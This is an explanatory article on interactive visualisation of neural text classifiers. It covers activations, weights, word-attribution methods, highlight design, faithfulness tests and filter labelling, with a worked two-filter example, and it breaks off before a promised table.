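# Interactive visualisation of inputs, hidden features and parameters in neural text classifiers

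## What a neural text classifier computes and what can be shown of it

Interactive visualisation of a neural text classifier shows the inside of the program next to the text it labels, so that a person can trace how the label came about by clicking and editing. The field takes its models from natural language processing and its methods from visual analytics, the branch of computer science that builds interactive displays for reasoning about large amounts of data. Most users build or check models and want to know why the classifier labelled a review negative, or whether a batch of errors has a common cause.

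Text classification assigns each text one label from a fixed, usually short list. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) uses four standard collections: IMDB film reviews and SST-2 phrases (positive or negative), AG News articles (four topics) and DBPedia entries (14 categories). Other common tasks are sorting questions by the kind of answer they require and separating opinion from plain description.

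A large language model can also classify text from a written instruction, but small dedicated classifiers remain competitive. On AG News, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, measured 90.6% accuracy for DistilBERT, a network with 66 million weights that they trained on 10,000 labelled articles, against 89.0% for a prompted model with 27 billion weights and 84.8% for one with 397 billion. Naive Bayes, a word-counting method with no neural network, reached 89.1%. They scored the prompted models on only 500 texts, so a gap of a point or two means little, and on Amazon product reviews the prompted models were clearly more accurate (about 98% against 93.5% for DistilBERT). For visualisation, access to a model's internals matters more than these differences in accuracy. The owner of a dedicated classifier can run it on their own machine and inspect every internal number.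 Valdes Gonzalez points out that a hosted language model typically returns an answer without comparable class scores.

### Text, activations and weights

A classifier first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for its embedding, a list of numbers. Everything after that is arithmetic, and most of it repeats one small step. A unit takes the values *a*₁, *a*₂, … that reach it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant called the bias:

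*z* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

The unit then applies a simple function to *z*. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

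A tool can therefore show three things: the text the user typed, the activations and the weights. The activations are the values that the units take for that text, and they change with the text. The weights, also called parameters, stay the same for every text once training has ended. The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) also treats learned weights and activations as separate things to visualise. Multiplying an activation by the weight on an outgoing connection gives the edge contribution, which is the amount that one unit passes to the next for that text.

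A hidden feature is a pattern in the text that a unit responds to, such as "a negated compliment". It isn't stored in any file, so a person has to infer it from the texts that activate the unit or from the unit's incoming weights, and may be mistaken.

Embeddings are hard to classify as either inputs or parameters. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, train the table of embeddings along with the rest of the network, so its entries are parameters, but the input text determines which entries are used.

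### Four routes from words to a label

In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The input is often a bag of words, which records how many times each word occurs, or a sum of word embeddings, the variant that *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) describes. The tutorial *Interpreting and Visualizing Neural Networks for Text Processing* builds such a network with five hidden units to predict film ratings, and writes it as *y* = *g*(*x*ᵀ*W*₁)ᵀ*W*₂. Here *x* holds the word counts, *W*₁ the weights from words to hidden units, *g* an S-shaped function and *W*₂ the weights from hidden units to the rating. *W*₁ is easy to read. For example, the largest weights into one of the hidden units belong to "worst", "awful", "waste" and "horrible". But a word's effect on the rating also depends on *W*₂ and *g*, so it can't be read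 from any single weight. Both kinds of input also discard word order, so the network can't distinguish "not good, bad" from "not bad, good".

A convolutional network preserves local word order. Its hidden units are filters, small blocks of weights that slide along the text and produce one value for each run of, say, three adjacent words. The row of values from one filter is its feature map. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each feature map, so a text of any length yields the same number of values, which a final layer turns into logits. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) uses 100 filters each for runs of three, four and five words over embeddings of 300 numbers, giving 300 pooled values per sentence and 360,000 filter weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a smaller example with 11 tokens, four filters of width two, five filters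 of width four, nine pooled values and two outputs. Max-pooling makes a label easier to trace because each pooled value comes from one identifiable phrase. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) note in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* that a phrase no filter selects has no influence on the decision.

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a list of activations called the hidden state. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, write the step as *h*ₜ = RNN(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁), so the new hidden state depends on the current word's embedding and the previous hidden state. The weights are the same at every word. In the simplest classifiers, the hidden state at the last word represents the whole text and is the input to the softmax layer. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control what the state retains.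 Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained sentiment classifiers with 60 hidden units. A plain recurrent network distinguished positive from negative sentences with 85.0% accuracy, and an LSTM with 87.0%. Each unit has a value at every word, which a tool can plot as a curve along the sentence. One difficulty is that a word may affect the label through a hidden state many words later.

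A transformer processes all positions of the text together. In each layer, attention weights set how much each position draws on the values at other positions. Despite their name, these weights are not parameters, because the model computes them anew for each text. Many transformer classifiers are encoders such as BERT. Developers first train an encoder to fill in hidden tokens in a large body of text, then train it further on labelled examples. The review *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) describes the same two stages for decoder models, which learn to predict the next token instead. To obtain a label, Valdes Gonzalez adds one layer of weights on top of the hidden state at a marker token that represents the whole text. Transformers also produce many more values to draw. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*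 (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examines a BERT news classifier with 768 activations per token in the chosen layer, or 38,400 for an article of 50 tokens.

### A model small enough to work by hand

This example uses an invented sentiment classifier with the same layout as Kim's network and two filters that each cover two adjacent words. Its vocabulary has four words, each with a two-number embedding: *not* = (0, 1), *good* = (1, 0), *film* = (0, 0) and *very* = (0, 0).

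- Filter A has weights (0, 0) for the first word and (1, 0) for the second, and a bias of 0.
- Filter B has weights (0, 1) for the first word and (1, 0) for the second, and a bias of −1.

After ReLU, the model keeps each filter's maximum and computes the logit for "positive" as A − 2B. The logit for "negative" is always 0, so softmax reduces to *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−logit)).

| Text | Word pair | Filter A | Filter B before ReLU | Filter B after ReLU |
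|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good film | not good | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| not good film | good film | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| very good film | very good | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| very good film | good film | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

For "not good film", the pooled values are A = 1 and B = 1, so the logit is 1 − 2 = −1 and the probability of "positive" is 0.27. For "very good film", the pooled values are A = 1 and B = 0, so the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.73.

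Filter B behaves like a logical "and". It adds 1 for *not* in the first place and 1 for *good* in the second, and the bias cancels either one on its own, so only *not good*, in that order, gives a positive score. Filter scores in trained networks can be broken down by word in the same way. In a model for electronics reviews, Jacovi and colleagues found a filter that gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, of which 1.58 came from "still", 1.22 from "working" and 3.62 from "perfect".

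Suppose a user sees only the text, with each word shaded by a score. One simple score is the logit for the full text minus the logit when zeros replace the word's embedding. In "not good film", *not* scores −2, *good* scores −1 and *film* scores 0. In "very good film", *good* scores +1. The shading correctly shows each word's effect on the output, but it does not show why *good* lowers the logit in the first text and raises it in the second.

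A display of activations alone would list (1, 1) for one sentence and (1, 0) for the other. The user could see that filter B accounts for the difference and trace its value back to the phrase "not good", but could not tell whether the filter makes a positive classification more or less likely. If its final weight were +2 instead of −2, the activations would be the same, but the classifier would give "not good film" a 0.95 probability of being positive.

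From the weights alone, a user could tell that filter B always pushes towards "negative", and twice as hard per unit of activation as filter A pushes towards "positive". The user could not tell whether B was active on a given sentence, but could use the weights to make predictions about new texts. For example, filter A has zero weights for the first word of a pair, so it does not respond to *good* at the start of a text, and the two-word text "good film" gets a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5.

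The three displays together show the full computation. "Not good" sets B to 1, which the weight of −2 turns into an edge contribution of −2. *Good* also sets A to 1, which contributes +1, so the sum is −1. This also explains the odd score for *good*, which adds 1 through filter A but subtracts 2 through filter B because it completes the negated phrase.

Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, printed a static figure like this for a trained network, showing a heatmap of word sensitivity, the filter values for each word and the role of the same words in the final layer side by side. They argued that a word heatmap alone combines all the filters and so hides the structure of the model. The gain looks modest in their own results, because ranking parts of speech by word sensitivity or by filter values gave almost the same order, with adjectives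 and adverbs at the top for sentiment. But each filter in their main model covered only one word at a time, so the model had no unit like filter B that could respond to a phrase, and the extra displays should be most useful for phrases.

### From coloured text to linked views

Researchers studied the internals of language networks long before the present tools existed. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces this work back to 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland cut their network for English past tenses down to eight inputs and eight outputs to see how rules showed up in its weights. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman visualised the hidden activations of recurrent networks and matched them to grammatical relations such as agreement.

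Coloured text visualisations came with the deep-learning revival. In 2014 Denil and colleagues used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, to score the sentences of film reviews, and printed the top-scoring ones in colour. In a check that many later papers skipped, they gave a separate Naive Bayes classifier only the top-scoring fifth of each review. It was right 82.7% of the time, against 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on a random fifth. A year later Li and colleagues drew heatmaps with one cell for every embedding dimension of every word. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) examined single units in networks that read text character by character. According to Strobelt and colleagues, some of these units tracked open parentheses or the start of a web address. All of these visualisations were static, so readers had to write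 code to examine a different sentence.

Drawings of the network itself, with units as dots and weights as lines, are among the oldest displays in the field. The best-known interactive one is TensorFlow Playground, a web page that Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) describe in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*. The thickness of a line shows the size of the weight, and its colour shows the sign. Inside each unit, a small heatmap can show the unit's response to every possible input because each input is just two numbers between −1 and 1. A ten-word sentence with 300-number embeddings has 3,000 numbers, too many to map this way. Large networks also have so many crossing lines that *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* calls the result a "hairball". *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026), a recent tool of the same kind, shows activations and weight updates together while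 a network trains. In a study with 31 people, it had the highest usability score of seven tools. Its demonstration uses the Iris data, a table of flower measurements, so it does not solve the problem of displaying text.

Systems that connect several views of a text model began to appear in about 2016. LSTMVis let users select a phrase and search for similar hidden states elsewhere. Facebook deployed ActiVis (2017) on its machine-learning platform. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Text Analytics*, by Nie, Healey and colleagues, introduced TNNVis, which drew the weights and activations of convolutional text models in one diagram. The newest system is SAEfarer, which Kerrigan and colleagues built around a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of thousands. In their news example, the autoencoder rewrites each token's 768 activations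 as eight active features out of a possible 6,144. SAEfarer links each feature to text snippets and to the classifier's predictions and errors, but none of its three tabs shows the classifier's weights.

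## Highlighting the words of the input

The simplest display of a text classifier colours each input word by its word score, which measures how much the word moved the prediction. Tools compute word scores in several ways, and the results can contradict each other. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four methods to score the words of one film-review sentence for the same BERT classifier. The word "eastwood" scored highest with one method, lowest with two and in the middle with the fourth. A developer who suspected the model of reacting to actors' names could not have told from these colours whether it did.

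### What the colour can stand for

In the formulas below, *f* is the logit of one class and **x**ᵢ is the embedding of word *i*. The gradient **g**ᵢ contains, for each number in the embedding, the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the words.

Gradient size reduces the list to a single number, usually its length:

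*s*ᵢ = √(*g*ᵢ₁² + *g*ᵢ₂² + …)

*Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) interprets high-scoring words as those that need to change least to change the class score most. Li and colleagues justified the method as a linear approximation, since close to the actual input the class score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the embedding numbers. In their heatmaps for "I hate the movie", the word "hate" stands out in all three recurrent models. But they found the approximation misleading for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Their simplest model had high scores only in the second clause, yet it classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause.

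Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

*s*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *g*ᵢ₂*x*ᵢ₂ + …

This score has a sign, so it can separate words that raise the logit from words that lower it.

A deletion score, such as the one computed earlier for the two-filter classifier, needs no gradients:

*s*ᵢ = *f*(full text) − *f*(text with word *i* blanked)

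A tool can blank a word by setting its embedding to zero, replacing it with a mask token or deleting it from the text.

LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, blanks many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs:

*f* ≈ *c* + *s*₁*z*₁ + *s*₂*z*₂ + …

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is blank. The fit gives more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original, and the fitted coefficients are the word scores. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when the model's internals are unavailable.

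Bastings and colleagues also tested integrated gradients, which addresses the problem that gradients can shrink to almost nothing when a model gives its answer a very high probability. The method moves from a neutral input, such as all-zero embeddings, to the real embeddings in small steps. It averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the real and neutral embeddings.

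### Why "good" gets a negative score

The invented two-filter classifier is small enough to compute all of these scores by hand. In "not good film", both filters take their maximum from the pair "not good". Let *u* be the second number in the embedding of *not* and *v* the first number in the embedding of *good*. Both equal 1. Filter A is then *v*, filter B is *u* + *v* − 1, and the logit for "positive" is

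*v* − 2(*u* + *v* − 1) = 2 − 2*u* − *v*

The logit changes by −2 per unit of *u* and by −1 per unit of *v*, and small changes to *film* do not affect it. Gradient times input therefore gives scores of −2 for *not*, −1 for *good* and 0 for *film*, the same as blanking each word.

Both methods show only the total effect of *good*, −1, which is the sum of +1 through filter A and −2 through filter B. A word that contributed −1 through a single filter would have the same colour.

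| Method | *not* | *good* | *film* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 2 | 1 | 0 | (unsigned) |
| Gradient times input | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Blanking one word | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| LIME, all eight versions weighted equally | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero embeddings | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

LIME gives *good* a score of 0 because the word raises the logit by 1 when *not* is absent and lowers it by 1 when *not* is present. With integrated gradients, *good* has a slope of +1 along the first half of the path, before filter B switches on, and −1 along the second half. Blanking measures only the effect of removing *good* from this text. Each score in the table is correct by its method's definition, but a user would see *good* as moderately negative in one display and uncoloured in another.

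Blanking and gradient times input do not always agree either. If filter B had a bias of −1.5 instead of −1, blanking would score *not* at −1 and *good* at 0, while gradient times input would still give −2 and −1. They would differ because filter B would switch off partway through the removal of either word, which the gradient at the starting point does not reflect.

### From scores to colours

An unsigned score needs one hue that runs from pale to dark, while a signed score needs two hues that meet at a neutral colour. A signed score also needs a reference class, because its sign depends on the class. *Not* scores −2 for the logit of "positive", which is +2 towards "negative", the label the model chose. Bastings and colleagues reversed some methods' rankings so that a positive score always meant support for the prediction. Without a legend that names the class, a user can't tell whether red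 marks a negative word or evidence against the label.

The designer must also choose which score gets the darkest shade. Scaling within each sentence gives it to the largest score in that sentence. The word *good* would then have half the full intensity in "not good film" and full intensity in "very good film", where blanking gives it +1 and the other words 0. Yet the size of its score is 1 in both. Scaling across the dataset fixes this, but a few extreme texts can then leave most sentences almost white.

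Transformer classifiers often split a word into pieces, so the pieces' scores must be combined to highlight the whole word. Suppose a model reads "unwatchable" as three tokens with scores of −1.5, +0.5 and −0.2. Their sum is −1.2, their mean is −0.4 and the largest in size is −1.5. The sum preserves the total for methods whose scores add up to the change in the output. With unsigned scores, however, a sum favours rare words because the tokeniser cuts them into more pieces. Blanking the whole word avoids choosing how to combine scores, but it needs another run of the model for each word.

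Words can be marked in ways other than background colour. Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues (2016), in *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques*, ranked nine techniques in crowdsourced experiments and found that a larger font worked best. Johnson's slides on the paper describe a first experiment in which 45 people searched under time pressure for 20 highlighted words among 673. Borders and colour also did well, while italics and wide letter spacing did badly, perhaps because ordinary text already contains slanted strokes and gaps. In a second experiment, 30 people looked for words marked in one way and ignored words marked in another, and some pairs of techniques interfered with each other. Johnson lists bold type with a yellow background among the workable pairs for showing two equally important properties, such as a word score and a search match.

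These experiments tested only yes-or-no marks, so the ranking is a better guide to marking the top five words than to shading every word by degree. Font size has a particular weakness for graded scores, because the length of a word and the height of its letters distort comparisons of size, though less than designers tend to assume (Alexander, Chang and colleagues, 2017, *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*).

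Highlights can also get in the way of reading. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) describes a tool for browsing document collections that shades important words yellow and lets readers turn the shading off for close reading. There is little evidence that highlights help reading itself. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) reports promising trends, but from only 12 participants.

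### How readers misread highlights

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people correctly interpret colours that show how important each word was to a model. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 English review sentences each, with the words shaded in red, and asked them to rate one word's importance to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random. If people had interpreted the shading as intended, nothing else about a word should have affected its rating.

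The 7,500 ratings depended mostly on the shade, as they should, but they also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind longer words. Ratings were lower for words in long sentences and higher for words with a strong sentiment, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what should matter. One participant rated a red full stop 3 out of 7 because they could not see why a full stop would be important. Others treated a very pale shade as no colour.

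A word's rank within its sentence also affected the ratings, beyond the effect of its shade. Some participants wrote that they had compared the word with its darker neighbours. This weakens the case for a dataset-wide colour scale, because readers may still judge a shade against the rest of the sentence even if it means the same score everywhere.

The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment model. The evidence is firmest for word length, which biased the ratings in all three studies. Sentence length, rank and practice each had an effect in two studies, and sentiment in only one.

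The third study also compared two remedies. One used bars in a separate strip, where a long word gets no more space than a short one, and almost completely removed the effect of word length. The other adjusted each shade by the error that the first study predicted. This removed a drift in the ratings over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. Neither removed the effect of rank.

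Users may find bars less helpful and more frustrating than background colour. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 article abstracts, with word scores shown as background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlights at 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness with background colour and 1.75 with bars. Frustration was also highest with bars, at a score of 49, compared with 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text. The word scores were attention weights, which may be poor explanations, and five people are very few. Still, users liked bars least in this study, although people read them most accurately in the other, so a sensible design would use background colour in the text and offer bars for close comparisons.

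### Whether the scores match the model

Even a reader who decodes every shade correctly will go wrong if the scores do not reflect what the model computed. The usual check removes the highlighted words and watches the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the two standard measures, where *p* is the probability of the model's answer:

- Comprehensiveness is the average, over several values of *k*, of log *p*(full text) − log *p*(text without the top *k* words). Higher is better.
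- Sufficiency is the average of log *p*(full text) − log *p*(top *k* words alone). Lower is better.

In "not good film", the top word is *not*. Removing it lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.73 to 0.27, which supports the highlight. However, keeping only *not* gives a probability of 0.50, because filter B needs both words of "not good", and this is evidence against the highlight.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradient scores fail because sensitivity to tiny changes does not predict the effect of the larger edits that people make. It also faults deletion scores because the blanked text is unlike the inputs the model was trained on, so the model may react more to the strangeness of the text than to the loss of the word. The same objection applies to tests that check scores by deleting words.

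In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) reply to one version of this criticism by arguing that a text can look like nonsense to a person without harming the test, since the test concerns the model. In their own tests, they replace words with the mask token where the model has one. This only partly answers the criticism, because Bastings and colleagues found that LIME worked better with the unknown-word token than with the mask token in almost all configurations. Bastings and colleagues suspect the reason is that the mask token does not occur in the final round of training.

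Edin and colleagues identify a different flaw, which affects comparisons between models. For example, suppose two linear models each have four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each input contributes exactly its weight to the output, so the weights are perfect attribution scores for both models. Comprehensiveness, the average drop in output as inputs are removed one by one from the highest score down, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model's explanation appears better only because that model relies on fewer inputs.

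The same happens in trained networks. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest achievable value was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared such values across models. Their remedy searches for the lowest and highest values that any word order can achieve and rescales the result:

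normalised value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This often changed which model appeared better explained, but mostly preserved the ranking of scoring methods within one model. Someone choosing a highlighting method for a single classifier can therefore use the plain test. The search is also slow, taking about ten minutes for a 512-token text.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another bias, in comparisons between scoring methods. Some tests remove information in proportion to the scores, so the amount removed depends on whether a method spreads its scores widely or concentrates them on a few words. The paper proposes a correction that accounts for the expected loss of information.

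A good result on a deletion test does not guarantee a complete explanation. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest in a hate-speech dataset caused a large drop in accuracy, yet the method often picked out only a few toxic keywords and missed words that mattered because of their context. *DMDIntel* proposes a rival scoring method, so its comparison may be biased, but the mechanism is plausible. If masking a few words is enough to change the label, finding the rest adds little to the test score.

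Some researchers instead check whether the scores add up to the change in output between a blank text and the full one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this among several non-equivalent tests of faithfulness, and notes that methods designed to have this property pass trivially. In the invented classifier, the logit goes from 0 for a blank text to −1 for "not good film". Integrated gradients sum to −1 and pass, while gradient times input sums to −3 and fails. No set of scores could pass every reasonable test here, because blanking *not* alone raises the logit by 2 and blanking *good* alone raises it by 1, but blanking both raises it by only 1. Edin and colleagues give a similar example with a model that needs at least one of two words, and conclude that such tests break down when words interact.

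To test highlighting methods against a known answer, Bastings and colleagues added 20% more training examples, in which invented tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token was enough. In the harder ones, a token counted only if a second one was also present, or the order of two tokens decided the label. Models trained on this data labelled test texts with the planted tokens almost perfectly, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens at the top.

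The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method placed in the top one or two positions. Each range covers the nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of shortcut.

| Word score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from mask or unknown-word tokens | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
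| LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

Gradient size was the best choice for BERT, even though other researchers had rejected it because it has no sign. On the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts, so a user would typically have seen only one part of the rule. Averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its length lowered the result for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. For LIME, 1,000 altered texts were clearly better than 100, but 3,000 added little.

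This experiment provides the most direct evidence on which highlights to trust, but it used one training run per model, and planted tokens are cleaner than the cues in real data. It shows that a method's success on one architecture is a poor reason to use it on another. A tool builder could repeat the procedure on their own classifier before choosing a default method.

### One word across a whole dataset

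Colours in a single text can't show whether a word has the same effect elsewhere, so some tools collect a word's scores from every text that contains it. But averaging these scores can hide how the effect varies. In the invented classifier, *good* scores −1 in "not good film" and +1 in "very good film", so it averages 0, the same as *film*, which never has any effect. A total has the same problem, and it also grows with the word's frequency.

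Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models*, plot each occurrence of a word as a separate point and list the surrounding text beside the plot. They examined a convolutional network that classified film reviews and was right about 94% of the time on those with gender-related words. Nevertheless, a list of its most influential words ranked "women" among the most negative. The plot showed that most occurrences of "women" pushed the model towards a negative label, whereas the scores for "men" followed a different pattern, especially in positive reviews that the model had wrongly labelled negative. The text around "women" was often not negative.

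The researchers then replaced "people" with "women" in a short sentence about people in a film reacting to a crisis, and the label changed from positive to negative. This was only one sentence, but it confirmed the suspicion without relying on the word scores, which could have differed with another scoring method. They also compared a classifier of toxic comments with a version its developers had retrained to reduce bias. The word "gay" often pushed comments towards "toxic" in the original model, but its scores clustered near zero in the retrained one.

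## Matching hidden units to words in convolutional and recurrent classifiers

Word scores add together the effects of all the hidden units, so they hide the two opposite roles of *good* in "not good film". A tool can list the units separately, but a reader can't tell from an entry such as "unit 57: 1.8" what the unit detects. To help the user label the unit, the tool runs a large collection of texts through the classifier, records the unit's activation on each and shows the snippets where it was highest, called the unit's activating examples. The user then guesses which hidden feature the snippets share.

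*A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* gives an early example of labelling filters by the phrases that activate them most. Its sentiment classifier had 288 first-layer filters, each covering seven adjacent words. For some filters, the top five phrases were full of praise or complaint. One filter had "not" or "n't" in every phrase and another had "too", while others responded to constructions such as "as … as".

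Hidden units are easier to label in convolutional networks than in recurrent ones, because a convolutional filter covers only a few words at a time, while a recurrent unit's activation can depend on every word so far.

### Tracing a pooled value back to its phrase

If a tool stores the position of the value that max-pooling keeps, it can highlight the phrase that produced that value. In the invented two-filter classifier, the stored position links filter B's pooled value of 1 to "not good".

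The same step is misleading for "very good film". Filter B responds to negated praise, and its values before ReLU are 0 and −1. The tool would therefore highlight "very good", even though the filter contributes nothing to the logit. This happens because max-pooling always selects a phrase, even when none fits. Jacovi and colleagues call such phrases accidental, and call a phrase deliberate if it is selected because the filter scores it highly. They use a threshold for each filter to separate the two.

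They first assign the filter to the class with its largest outgoing weight. Then they run the classifier on many texts and calculate the purity of each possible threshold *t*:

purity(*t*) = (texts with a pooled value of at least *t* that the model assigns to the filter's class) / (all texts with a pooled value of at least *t*)

The threshold is the lowest value with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose a filter for "positive" has pooled values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3 on six texts, and the model labels the first and third texts negative and the rest positive. A threshold of 0.2 includes all six texts, four of them positive, which gives a purity of 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 includes five texts, four of them positive, which gives a purity of 0.80. The tool would therefore ignore any phrase that scores below 0.5.

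Jacovi and colleagues tested the idea on a film-review classifier by setting all values below the thresholds to zero. This removed about 44% of the pooled values, and the model's performance improved slightly. Nearly half of the phrases that a simple trace would highlight were therefore of no use to the model. One filter lost 99.99% of its values and was effectively unused. The purity cut-off of 0.75 will not suit every network, however. These models had only 10 or 50 filters. In a larger network, each filter matches the final label less often, so the same cut-off would discard more phrases.

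Thresholds make the biggest difference when the text has no evidence for one of the classes. In a ten-filter model, one filter for the "negative" class selected "good protection" from a glowing product review, because every filter must select a phrase. The thresholds removed such phrases from the explanation.

### Filters that respond to several kinds of phrase

A short list of top phrases suggests that each filter has a single pattern. Jacovi and colleagues checked this by splitting each phrase's score into the contributions of its words, as in the earlier example "still working perfect". They then grouped the phrases above the threshold by how the contributions were spread over the three word positions. One filter in a model of business reviews had two groups:

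| Share of phrases | Example | Average contribution of words 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | was super intriguing | 0.75, 1.97, 2.79 |
| 17% | go wrong when | 2.87, 2.17, 0.12 |

In these reviews, "go wrong" almost always follows a negation, as in "can't go wrong", so it fits a filter that supports the class "positive". It looks like a mistake because the negation lies just outside the filter's three words. Users who saw only the first group would miss this use of the filter, and those who saw the groups mixed together might conclude that the filter was broken.

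A filter's top-scoring phrases also can't show what it rejects. In a model of electronics reviews, one filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 and "is not useful" a score of 2.86, because "not" in the second position contributed −3.4. The filter responds to praise only when it isn't negated. Jacovi and colleagues find this condition by searching for low-scoring phrases that differ from a top phrase in one word.

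Labelling a filter from its weights alone, by taking the word that scores highest in each position, can describe inputs that the classifier never receives. For one filter, this method gives "poorly displaying landfill", which scores 10.28, while the highest-scoring phrase in real reviews is "poorly designed junk", at 7.31. On average, the best real phrases scored about 30% below the best possible ones. Many of the top words for a position never appear in a high-scoring phrase, so training did not correct their scores.

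Jacovi and colleagues propose a longer label for each filter, which gives its class, its threshold and a separate list for each group of phrases, with the near misses beside them. This label is more accurate than a list of the filter's top five phrases, but it takes much longer to read, especially for a model with hundreds of filters.

### Checking the labels

In a deeper convolutional network, the later units take their input from other units, so their activations don't trace back to one short phrase. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) label such units automatically in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*. They studied networks that read text character by character, including classifiers for AG News topics and Yelp reviews. For each unit, their program takes the ten training sentences with the highest average activation and cuts them into parts of words, words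 and phrases, which serve as candidate labels. It then repeats each candidate to make a text of normal length ("the ball the ball the ball …"), feeds this text to the network and keeps the three candidates that activate the unit most.

To measure whether a unit really responds to its labels, Na and colleagues define selectivity:

selectivity = (average activation with the labels − average activation without them) / (highest activation − lowest activation)

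For instance, a unit with activations between 0 and 1 that averages 0.6 on sentences containing its labels and 0.2 on other sentences has a selectivity of 0.4. In all the datasets, selectivity was highest for the repeated text, lower for ordinary sentences that contained a label, and lowest for random sentences. The result for ordinary sentences is more convincing, because real text doesn't repeat the same phrase dozens of times. It still slightly overstates selectivity, because the labels come from sentences in the same training data.

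Some units had sensible labels, such as one for the years 1999, 1969 and 1992. Others responded to something broader than a phrase. The sentences that most activated one late unit shared a tone but hardly any words, and the program labelled the unit with fragments such as "very disappointing". A user could easily mistake this one example of a general sentiment for the unit's exact trigger.

Another check is whether people can use the labels. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) turned the activating phrases of each filter into a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that activated the filter more. They trained classifiers with 30 filters on very little data so that some filters would be bad. Ten crowdworkers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested. A filter got a high rating if their answers matched the class that its outgoing weights supported. The researchers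 then switched off the ten best-rated, ten middle-rated or ten worst-rated filters and retrained the last layer. If the clouds are good labels, removing the best-rated filters should harm the classifier most.

They repeated the experiment with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. Its units can also have negative activations, so each unit had two word clouds, one for words that pushed its activation up and one for words that pushed it down. The table shows the macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights each class equally, averaged over three training runs.

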